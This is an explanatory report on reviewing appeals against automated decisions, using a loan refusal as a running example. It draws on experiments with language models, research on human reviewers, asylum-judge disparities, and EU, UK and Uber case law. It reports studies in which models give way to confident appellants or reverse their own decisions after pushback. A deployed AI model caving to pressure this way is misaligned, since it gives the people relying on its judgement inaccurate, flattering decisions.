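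In all 200 runs, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann considered legally correct. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, while some older models that did not reason step by step before answering did slightly worse than the judges.

This is the best evidence from these experiments that a language model can respond to the merits. Every run included a memorandum arguing for the wrong answer, and GPT-5 never accepted it. But the 200 runs were variations on one case, and the model had no earlier decision to defend and no applicant sending follow-up messages. Despite its perfect score here, it could still do poorly in the conditions that Kim and Khashabi tested.

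Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion, so the 52 per cent does not mean that they were guessing. They applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law, on Klerman and Spamann's reading, called for it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's flexible standard and 8 under Wyoming's fixed rule, as one would expect if judges were using the freedom the standard gave them. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota law requires the answer the experiment counted as correct.

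The lender's threshold of 60 works like the Wyoming rule. A reviewer that behaved like GPT-5 would delete the false missed payment, recalculate the score as 59, and refuse the loan however well the applicant explained the illness. The lender could instead tell the reviewer to approve anyone who is likely to repay. That instruction is closer to the South Dakota standard and would make the doctor's letter relevant. So whether the argument about illness can succeed may depend more on the lender's instructions than on how well the model reasons.

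Even a flexible instruction might not produce flexible decisions. GPT-5 reached the expected result as uniformly under the South Dakota standard as under the Wyoming rule. This is reassuring if the standard has one correct answer, but less so if it is meant to leave room for judgement. Neither experiment has shown that GPT-5 can grant leniency to an applicant who asks for it over the last point.

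### The age of the models

Developers replace language models quickly, so the date of a test matters. The table shows when the models in these experiments came out.

| Experiment | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| Kim and Khashabi, multiple-choice challenges | GPT-4o mini (July 2024); DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 (December 2024); GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) |
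| Suttle and Lillis, split appeal cases | Qwen3 in two sizes (April 2025); Mistral Small 3.2, Magistral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (mid-2025); DeepSeek 3.1 and GPT-5 nano (August 2025); Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025); Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025); GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025); Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| Posner and Saran, war crimes appeal | GPT-4o (May 2024); GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Llama 4 Scout (April 2025); Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (mid-2025); Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
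| Posner and Saran, car accident | GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), among others |

The newest of these models is from early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. The trend on plain legal questions is encouraging. GPT-4o tended to avoid the damages cap, as the human judges did, while GPT-5, released 15 months later, applied it whenever the law required. The 84.5 per cent success rate for bare assertions comes only from models released by April 2025, and is probably the most outdated figure here.

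Models that improve at legal reasoning do not necessarily improve as much at resisting pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than every model that Kim and Khashabi tested, and it was among the hardest to move with an argument in a new prompt. But it still changed sides more than half the time when the argument followed its own decision. Differences between companies were also larger than progress alone would suggest, since GPT-5.1 came out only two months later and moved in the opposite direction.

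A lender would therefore have to test the particular model it uses, set up as applicants will encounter it, and retest after every change. Suttle and Lillis had this problem when Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro between their main experiment and their follow-up. They could rerun the original prompts on its successor for comparison. A lender whose model was withdrawn would also have to decide what to do about applicants whose appeals the old model had refused.

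## Whether human reviewers correct errors and treat appellants alike

Language models sometimes give way to confident appellants or favour the first argument they read. These faults count against automated review only if people do better. The case for human review assumes that the reviewer will notice a missed payment recorded in error, take a doctor's letter seriously, and treat the next applicant with the same kind of letter in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from studies of tasks that only partly resemble appeals.

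### Call workers and a faulty score

In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff software that used hundreds of items from public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Call workers decide whether the county should investigate a family reported for possible neglect or abuse. If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed outside the home, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

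Because of a software fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low for some families and too high for others. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using records of 11,802 calls from before and after the software was introduced.

The workers used their own judgement as well as the scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. The investigators' findings suggest that the workers were right. In the same band, more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

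They were worse at catching scores that were too high. Workers sent 66 per cent of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, and 57 per cent of those labelled "mandatory" by mistake. Below the top of the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw little sign that workers corrected overestimates. This is discouraging for appellants, who usually complain that their risk was overestimated. The false missed payment makes the loan applicant look riskier, just as the fault did with some of these families. A call worker may fear leaving a child in danger more than investigating a family needlessly, and a credit officer may fear a bad loan more than a wrongful refusal.

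The formula that gave break-even shares for language models also applies here. Workers overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken labels and 34 per cent of all labels, so they must have overridden fewer than 34 per cent of the correct ones. Their break-even share is therefore below 44 per cent, which is not obviously better than the models' 34 to 45 per cent. The comparison is rough because a worker could have a good reason to drop a correctly labelled case, since the score measures only one kind of risk and the county can't investigate everybody.

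De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did as well as they did because they had heard the call and could open the original records, where the entries were still correct. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. Nobody knows whether staff who had always worked with a score would have caught as many errors.

### The same information as the machine

Sele and Chugunova, whose participants mostly preferred an algorithm's recommendations to a human's, also tested whether people improve the recommendations they receive. The 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, predicted American teenagers' scores in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each teenager, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended answer. Some participants had to accept the recommendation. The others could change it, and earned more money the closer their answer was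 to the actual score.

People who could change the recommendations made slightly worse predictions, missing by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4 for those who could not. They changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they had not been lazy. But they changed the worst recommendations a little less often than the others (60 per cent against 64), and by smaller amounts.

This makes sense given the information they had. If a teenager with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, nothing in the nine facts would show it, and a person reading them would find the algorithm's bad guess as plausible as its good ones. A bank employee who sees only the lender's own record of the missed payment is in the same position. Sele and Chugunova accept that people with more expertise or better information might do better. The loss of accuracy was small, about 3 per cent of the average error.

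Participants chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its answers. They also strongly agreed that a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. An organisation could therefore gain acceptance by adding a person but get slightly worse decisions, which is the outcome Green warns about.

### Advice that people already agree with

These results don't fit a simple explanation based on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons to reject it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias by giving people a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

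A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made the prediction. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, so it may not hold for professionals.

Police officers in the Netherlands were selective in another way, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional intuition in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, reported in *‘Just like I thought’*. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. A reviewer who behaves like this protects an appellant from a bad score if the reviewer's intuition is sound, but not if the reviewer shares the software's bias.

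In the newest experiment, people seemed most biased when they decided alone. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles drew on real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from a supposed AI, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The difference between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for White candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with the chart as well.

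But each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. The decisions made alone covered only four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points. An unbiased person who was right 60 per cent of the time, about the average here, would show gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions. Even so, the measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are poor evidence that advice made anybody fairer.

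The experiment is more informative about deference. The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about 50 per cent. Participants agreed with 59 per cent, or 57 per cent when they also saw the chart, so they gave a little weight to advice that was no better than chance.

All of these experiments used scores, short predictions or one-line recommendations. A reviewer today may instead receive a page of fluent reasons from a language model, and none of the experiments tested whether that is harder to reject.

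### Changing a mind that is already made up

An appellant may also face a reviewer who has already decided. People who start from an estimate often adjust it too little when they learn more, which psychologists call anchoring. Academic peer review offers a way to study this because, at many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, the authors write a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then revise their scores.

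Reviewers of academic papers seldom change their scores after authors reply. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, report that fewer than 10 per cent of reviews changed score at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2016. At a language-processing conference in 2018, 13 per cent of scores changed, which probably affected the outcome for 6.6 per cent of papers. One conference organiser called rebuttals useless except for being "cathartic to authors", but 96 per cent of authors surveyed at another conference wanted the chance to reply.

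Reviewers might rarely change their scores because they are stubborn or because the rebuttals are weak. To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues had 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students, review the same invented paper. Half saw its main results in an animated chart, and the other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the results looked much weaker. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. If they were anchored to their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of reviewers who saw the working chart from the start.

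| Score | Frozen chart, first score | Same reviewers, revised | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of the evidence, out of 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the reviewers who had seen the working chart throughout. The gap disappeared in ratings of the strength of the evidence, which the frozen chart affected most directly, and shrank by about three-quarters in the overall score. But scores varied more than the researchers had planned for, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of anchoring. The 13 least confident reviewers of the frozen chart gave lower final scores than their counterparts, but that group is too small to rely on.

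Rebuttals in peer review resemble appeals because someone with a stake in the result reads the reasons for an unwelcome judgement, responds to them, and asks for reconsideration. They are most like a loan appeal heard by the employee who refused the loan. But rebuttals come before the final decision, and they go to volunteers who are experts in the subject and are often comparing many papers.

The experiment resembles an appeal less than a real rebuttal does. No author argued with the reviewers, the new evidence was clear, and nobody had to admit a mistake because everyone could blame the web page. The result is somewhat reassuring for the loan applicant, whose bank statement is also a plain fact that the first decision-maker did not have. It is weaker evidence about the argument over the illness, or about an employee who would have to tell her manager that she had misread the doctor's letter.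 Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may defend their first position more when colleagues can see it.

A more basic problem may be that reviewers often don't engage with the rebuttal, so it can't persuade them whether or not they are anchored to their initial view. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers joined the discussion after the rebuttal for only 34 per cent of reviews.

### The judge who happens to get the file

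The asylum figures that Tasioulas quotes come from *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. Many of the applicants had already failed to persuade an asylum officer, so for them the hearing was in effect a second look. To compare similar cases, the researchers took applicants from one country in one court, and left out judges who had decided fewer than fifty such cases.

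| Court and applicants | One judge granted | Another judge granted |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, from Colombia | 5% | 88% |
| New York, from Albania | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco, from India | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, from China | 9% | 81% |

The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices. Clerks assign cases largely at random, so one judge is unlikely to have received nearly all the strong claims.

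Female judges also granted asylum more often than male judges, in 53.8 per cent of cases compared with 37.3 per cent. A difference remained after the researchers allowed for the judges' earlier careers, although it did not appear among asylum officers. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could not say which judges were right. An applicant with a strong claim has reason to fear the judge who grants asylum in 5 per cent of cases, but the judge who grants it in 96 per cent may be approving people who don't qualify.

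These figures are old, and a later analysis, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, found that the problem had grown. For a typical applicant, the choice of judge could change the chance of asylum by 56 percentage points, for example from 15 per cent to 71 per cent. If those two judges had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed about at least 56 of them.

Approval rates show only the minimum disagreement between judges, because two judges given the same cases could each approve half and choose entirely different people. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, estimated this disagreement among Canadian judges in refugee appeals, using a second judge's decision to check the first. He found that judges who approve the same share of claimants still disagree about the right decision for 13 per cent of them. In 1,000 cases, each judge would approve 65 people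 whom the other would refuse. His estimates of each judge's consistency matched lawyers' opinions of the judges' ability quite closely, which suggests that he was measuring something real.

The better language models did no worse than this when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments, changing their decisions in roughly 11 to 18 per cent of trials. The human figure measures how often people disagree with each other, whereas this one measures how often a model changes its own decision. The models' cases had also divided real judges. Still, whether changing one decision in seven is a reason to reject a model depends partly on how often the lender's own employees would disagree about the same file.

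### Who gains from being able to persuade a person

Immigration judges granted asylum to 45.6 per cent of applicants with a lawyer or other representative and to 16.3 per cent of those without one. If representation caused the whole difference, about 29 of every 100 unrepresented applicants lost a claim they would have won with a representative.

Having a lawyer probably did not cause the whole difference. Lawyers prefer cases they can win, and the statistical controls could not include the strength of each claim. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubt that this selection explains the whole gap, given its size. Two of them ran a legal clinic at Georgetown University that took any genuine, non-frivolous claim and often chose difficult ones to teach its students. Its clients won 89 per cent of the time.

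Good representatives find documents that support the applicant's story, and experts who can describe conditions in the country or the applicant's injuries. This helps stronger cases by giving the judge true information, but it also favours better-placed people, because an equally deserving applicant without a lawyer may never learn which documents matter. Similarly, a loan applicant whose sister works in a bank would know to send a payslip along with the doctor's letter. A reviewer who asked every applicant for the payslip would remove most of that advantage, and software could ask just as easily.

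The influence of dependants is harder to defend. Applicants who brought one dependant won 48.2 per cent of the time, while those who brought none won 42.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that families may seem more credible, or that judges may sympathise with people who have children to protect. Credibility is relevant to an asylum claim, but an applicant without children who has the same fear of persecution as a parent has an equally good claim to protection.

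Applicants may also have little influence on a judge. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* reports that machine learning can forecast the result at an early stage. If the result is settled before applicants speak, the hearing lets them be heard but gives them little influence on the decision. A predictable result can still be fair, though, because conditions in some countries make most claims strong.

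### What a useful reviewer needs

Better information has the most support. The call workers could consult sources outside the score and corrected many of its errors, while the students in Zurich had no extra information and made the predictions slightly worse. Those groups also differed in training, task and much else, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. The peer-review experiment adds support because the same people moved their scores most of the way to the right level once they saw the missing evidence. For the loan applicant, this makes the right to submit a bank statement more valuable than human review alone.

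There is moderate support for separating the review from the first decision, at least by hiding the machine's answer from the reviewer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged a series of defendants and received advice from a supposed AI either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when it came first. This supports having the reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the score. The evidence is weaker that the reviewer must be a different person from the one who made the first decision. The only direct test here is the peer-review experiment, which found no significant anchoring but could have missed some.

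The evidence that reviewers need time is mostly indirect, though the need seems obvious. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. They think the call workers benefited from having time to look at the records, but nobody measured how much time was enough. TRAC describes growing backlogs and pressure on immigration judges to work faster, but finds no definitive link between these and the judges' disagreements.

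Reviewers need some authority to change a result, since they can't correct it otherwise, but that authority need not be complete. The call workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a "mandatory" label and still overrode a third of those labels. None of these studies tested the effect of giving reviewers more or less authority.

Even a reviewer with all four may not treat appellants alike. Immigration judges can hear new evidence, had no part in the asylum officer's decision and have full power to grant the claim, yet the grant rates of two judges in the same building can differ by 91 percentage points. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals. In reply, the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky warns against drastic remedies and thinks some inconsistency has to be accepted, according to *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* from Washington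 University in St. Louis.

A further level of appeal may not help much. Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015) describes research by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, which found that the American immigration appeals process fails to produce consistency because only a small and skewed sample of cases reaches it. A strict judge's worst mistakes may never be among them. A lender can find such mistakes more easily by giving the same 100 appeals to two employees who don't know about each other and counting how often their decisions differ.

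## What the law requires of the reviewer and what appellants get

Few laws would require a lender to compare its reviewers in this way. Laws on automated decisions mostly guarantee that some review is available, and some require a person to carry it out. They specify much less about what the reviewer must read or how carefully.

### Procedures borrowed from human decisions

People who advise governments on these rules tend to start from the appeals they already know, as did most of the responses to Australia's draft ethics framework that Lyons and colleagues analysed. The college for Australian and New Zealand radiologists wanted complaints about AI in medicine to go to the bodies that already handle complaints about doctors. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability and liability rules for human and automated decisions. A policy centre at the University of Queensland said the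 basis of a decision and the ability to appeal it mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm had made it.

An applicant with a false entry in their file has the same interest in removing it whether a clerk or a model relied on it. But the familiar review procedures were developed to catch human mistakes, which tend to differ from one official to the next. Internal review has a second official check one file, which works well when the first official misread it. If a model misreads 10,000 files in the same way, 10,000 people each have to notice the mistake and appeal.

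Lyons and colleagues offer several explanations for the borrowing. The existing procedures may be the best ones. People also tend to like what is familiar, and the respondents may have found it hard to imagine anything else. The responses can't show which explanation is right. Most came from universities and companies, so they are a poor guide to what people subject to automated decisions would propose.

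A few respondents looked further. Deakin University thought that challenges to an algorithm's design might need new institutions, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, wanted safeguards inside the AI systems. National Australia Bank wanted equal treatment but warned that a decision remade by a human may be hard to reproduce.

Using a human reviewer also leaves open what the reviewer should do. Lyons and colleagues ask whether the reviewer would check the input data, examine how the algorithm works, or make a new decision, and what rules the reviewer would follow.

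Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows that a successful appeal against an automated decision may not correct the system that made it. For four years, the government used software to compare welfare payments with tax returns and send people bills for supposed overpayments. The law required the government to prove a debt, but in its letters it pressed people to prove they owed nothing. Recipients could appeal to an administrative tribunal, which overturned some of the debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

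The tribunal had much of what research on human reviewers recommends, including independence and the power to change the result, but its decisions did little for the many people who never appealed.

### Five answers to the same question

The table compares four laws with one private arbitration service. The Colorado entry describes the law as the state passed it in 2024.

| Rule or service | Who reviews | What the appellant may submit | Whether anyone must answer | Published figures on changed results |
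|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A person acting for the organisation that decided | Their point of view | Yes, normally within a month | None required |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The platform, supervised by qualified staff and not by software alone | A complaint with supporting reasons | Yes, with reasons | Platforms must report reversals |
| Brazilian data protection law, Article 20 | Unspecified | Unspecified | The organisation must explain its criteria on request | None required |
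| Colorado's AI Act | A person, if technically feasible | Corrections to personal data, and an appeal | The lender must explain the refusal, but has no express duty to answer the appeal | None required |
| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | A human arbitrator, working from an AI draft | Documents, and corrections to the AI's summary | Yes, in the award | Early figures concern time and cost |

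### A European right with a condition attached

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person consents, or if another law allows them. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

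*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) divides the right to contest into an explanation, human intervention and a way to appeal.

Under this article, the loan applicant could send in the bank statement and the doctor's letter and insist that a person look at them. The GDPR's general rules on requests give the lender a month to report what it has done, or up to three months if the request is complex. If the lender does nothing, it must explain why. However, the article does not list any grounds on which the applicant is entitled to win.

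The reviewer also works for the lender. According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance suggests that the organisation that made the decision should review it, but doesn't specify how.

Article 22(3) applies only when the original decision was based solely on automated processing. If a lender has a clerk approve each refusal, it can argue that a person made the decision and the article does not apply. The applicant's right to a human reviewer then depends on whether the clerk actually considered the application, which the applicant has little way of knowing.

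### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this problem in April 2023, in a case about four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and whose accounts it had closed. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, Uber told the drivers that its decisions were final. Three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

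Uber said that people had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of its risk team then had to decide. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. On paper, this process carefully combined automated and human decision-making.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on the drivers' claims against Uber and on a similar case against another ride-hailing company, Ola (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the appeal court overturned the District Court's decision on the role of Uber's human reviewers. The appeal court found no proof that their reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act".

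The appeal court looked for signs that a reviewer had dealt with the driver as well as the software. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków, Poland, had talked to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to close the account. There was also no evidence that three of the four drivers had been able to give their side. The fourth had a personal interview before Uber closed the account, and the court accepted that a person had probably been involved in that decision.

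A conversation with the driver is a sensible but imperfect test, because it leaves a record and shows that the reviewer had access to something the software did not. One employee might interview a driver and then do what the software recommended, while another might find a mistake in the trip records without ever speaking to the driver. Uber's case would have been stronger if it could have shown how often its team examined the software's accusations and rejected them.

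Article 22 did not cover the decision about the fourth driver because a person had been involved, so the court rejected the driver's request for information about the system. A driver who fails to persuade a reviewer may still need to know what the software reported.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises this consequence. The court had limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, relying partly on the English and French versions of the GDPR. Metikoš argues that both versions also allow a broader reading, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. An algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and the loan applicant needs to see the false entry just as much when a clerk has signed the refusal.

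### What the drivers won

The three drivers covered by Article 22 won a right to information. As Metikoš explains, the companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the weight of each, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court thought they could protect those secrets by withholding some details, and that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

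The drivers had trouble getting even a partial disclosure. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023, six months after the appeal. ADCU, a drivers' union that helped to bring the case, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had not given two drivers meaningful information about its decisions. The district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Even with the help of a union and a campaign group, the two drivers had to return to court to get what they had already won. Someone challenging a small loan refusal without such help would probably have given up.

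In a larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that software alone had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

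Uber disputes this and plans to appeal, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short, and that drivers could dispute them. Even a short suspension matters to a driver who depends on each week's fares. Uber also said that few people were affected, citing the 126 drivers it removed in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one reason for removal in one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions.

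The fine covers events from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for a regulator to rule on what had happened to them. The drivers receive none of the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

Another collective claim against Uber concerns decisions that individual appeals could not handle. In a court document published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, a foundation called WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. A driver might receive dozens of offers in a day. Even if each were serious enough to justify an appeal, the driver could not dispute them all with a human reviewer, and another driver would have taken the passenger before anyone answered. If the foundation is right,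 the practical remedy would have to be a change to the system.

These cases do not show how often an ordinary complaint under Article 22(3) succeeds. Organisations do not have to publish that figure, and the people who reach court are unlikely to be typical of those who complain.

### European and British law by late 2026

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the loan applicant's position. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, a lender had refused a loan using a score calculated by a credit agency. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable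 explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's version moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

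National governments resisted the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, an applicant can argue that automation wasn't necessary because the bank's staff approved loans without trouble before it bought the software. The clarification would largely defeat that argument, although the paper describes the compromise as keeping the article's basis in individual rights.

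The governments agreed their full negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but it is not yet law. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the final negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. KIberblick expects Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until then and throughout the talks.

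Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make many more decisions by software alone, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which raises much the same question that the Amsterdam court had to answer about Kraków. The loan applicant's case might fall under the stricter rules once the lender uses the doctor's letter, because the letter is health data.

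### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people at least six months to complain, free of charge, when an online platform removes their post or suspends their account. People who report a post have the same right if the platform leaves it up. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

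This wording rules out a system that decides complaints with no person involved, but it does not plainly require a person to consider each complaint from the beginning. A platform might have software recommend an answer and an employee approve it. If the employee spent 18 seconds on each recommendation, a court that reasoned as the Amsterdam judges did might well call the review symbolic. But the Amsterdam ruling concerned a different law and does not bind anyone interpreting this one.

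In one respect, the Act protects appellants better than Article 22(3) does. The right to complain applies whether software or a person made the original decision, so a platform can't avoid it by adding an employee to the process, and a user doesn't have to prove that the employee did nothing.

The Act also requires platforms to make it easy to submit complaints that are precise and properly supported. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram were not doing this, because their appeal forms did not appear to let people explain why they disagreed or add supporting evidence. Meta, which owns both platforms, disputed the finding, which is not a final decision.

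If the Commission is right, Meta could employ thoughtful human reviewers and still provide a poor appeal. For example, software might remove a photograph of an injured protester because it shows blood, when the person who posted it knows that a local newspaper published it with the injured man's consent. A reviewer who sees only the photograph and the rule may make the same mistake as the software, much as the students in Zurich failed to improve predictions when they had no extra information. Appellants need a way to explain their case at least as much as they need a human reviewer.

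The platform must tell users its decision and the reasons without undue delay, and inform them about independent dispute bodies that national regulators have certified. Such a body normally decides within 90 days. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees. But the body's decision does not bind the platform, which can still refuse to restore the post.

The Act is unusual in requiring figures. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how long they typically take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. They must separately report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and it is a mistake to use the reversal rate as a substitute for these figures.

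### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions. If people appeal against 2 per cent of them and reviewers overturn 30 per cent of those, there are 20,000 appeals and 6,000 changed decisions.

Neither the share of appeals that succeed nor the share of all decisions changed on appeal shows how often the platform is wrong. A critic who put the error rate at 30 per cent because 30 per cent of appeals succeeded would be assuming that the appealed decisions are typical of the rest. The platform could claim to be right 99.4 per cent of the time because it changed only 6,000 decisions in a million, but that assumes that nobody who stayed silent had anything to complain about.

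Both also assume that the reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that 8,000 of the appealed decisions were wrong and 12,000 were right. The reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong ones (4,800) and mistakenly overturn 10 per cent of the right ones (1,200), which gives the same 6,000 changed decisions. The overturn rate is still 30 per cent, although 40 per cent of the appealed decisions were wrong.

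The 980,000 decisions that nobody appealed matter far more. The table keeps the appeals the same and varies only the share of mistakes among those decisions.

| Wrong decisions among those not appealed | Wrong decisions in total | Error rate | Share of all wrong decisions that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (980) | 8,980 | 0.9% | 53% |
| 1% (9,800) | 17,800 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10% (98,000) | 106,000 | 10.6% | 5% |

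The platform would publish the same overturn rate in all three cases, even though the appeal system corrects more than half of the mistakes in the first and misses nearly all of them in the last.

An overturn rate can also fall when appealing becomes easier. If the platform adds a comment box and makes its form easier to find, more people with doubtful cases may appeal. Suppose appeals rise from 2 to 5 per cent of decisions and the overturn rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent. For every million decisions, the platform now overturns 10,000 instead of 6,000. A regulator who looked only at the rate might think the reviewers had become less willing to overturn decisions. Hiding the form could raise the rate, because the people who still appeal may be those with the strongest cases.

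Reversal rates at independent dispute bodies call for the same caution. Of the 14,000 people whose appeals failed in the original example, perhaps one in 100 takes the dispute to an independent body. If the body sides with half of those 140 people, it disagrees with the platform in 70 cases. The 140 disputes were probably among the most contestable cases, so this result doesn't show that the platform's own reviewers were wrong half the time. Some disputes may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the merits, such as a platform not sending the body the material it needed.

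To estimate the error rate, someone has to look at decisions that nobody appealed. The platform could draw 1,000 of them at random and have careful reviewers decide each one afresh. If they found 100 mistakes, the error rate among unappealed decisions would be about 10 per cent, give or take 2 percentage points. The estimate would depend on the reviewers' accuracy, and they would not have any information the users could have given them. Even so, this sample would provide better evidence about the system than the results of all 20,000 appeals.

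An overturn rate of zero across 20,000 appeals would strongly suggest that the appeals were a formality. The overturn rate can also help someone decide whether to appeal, provided that their case resembles earlier appellants' cases.

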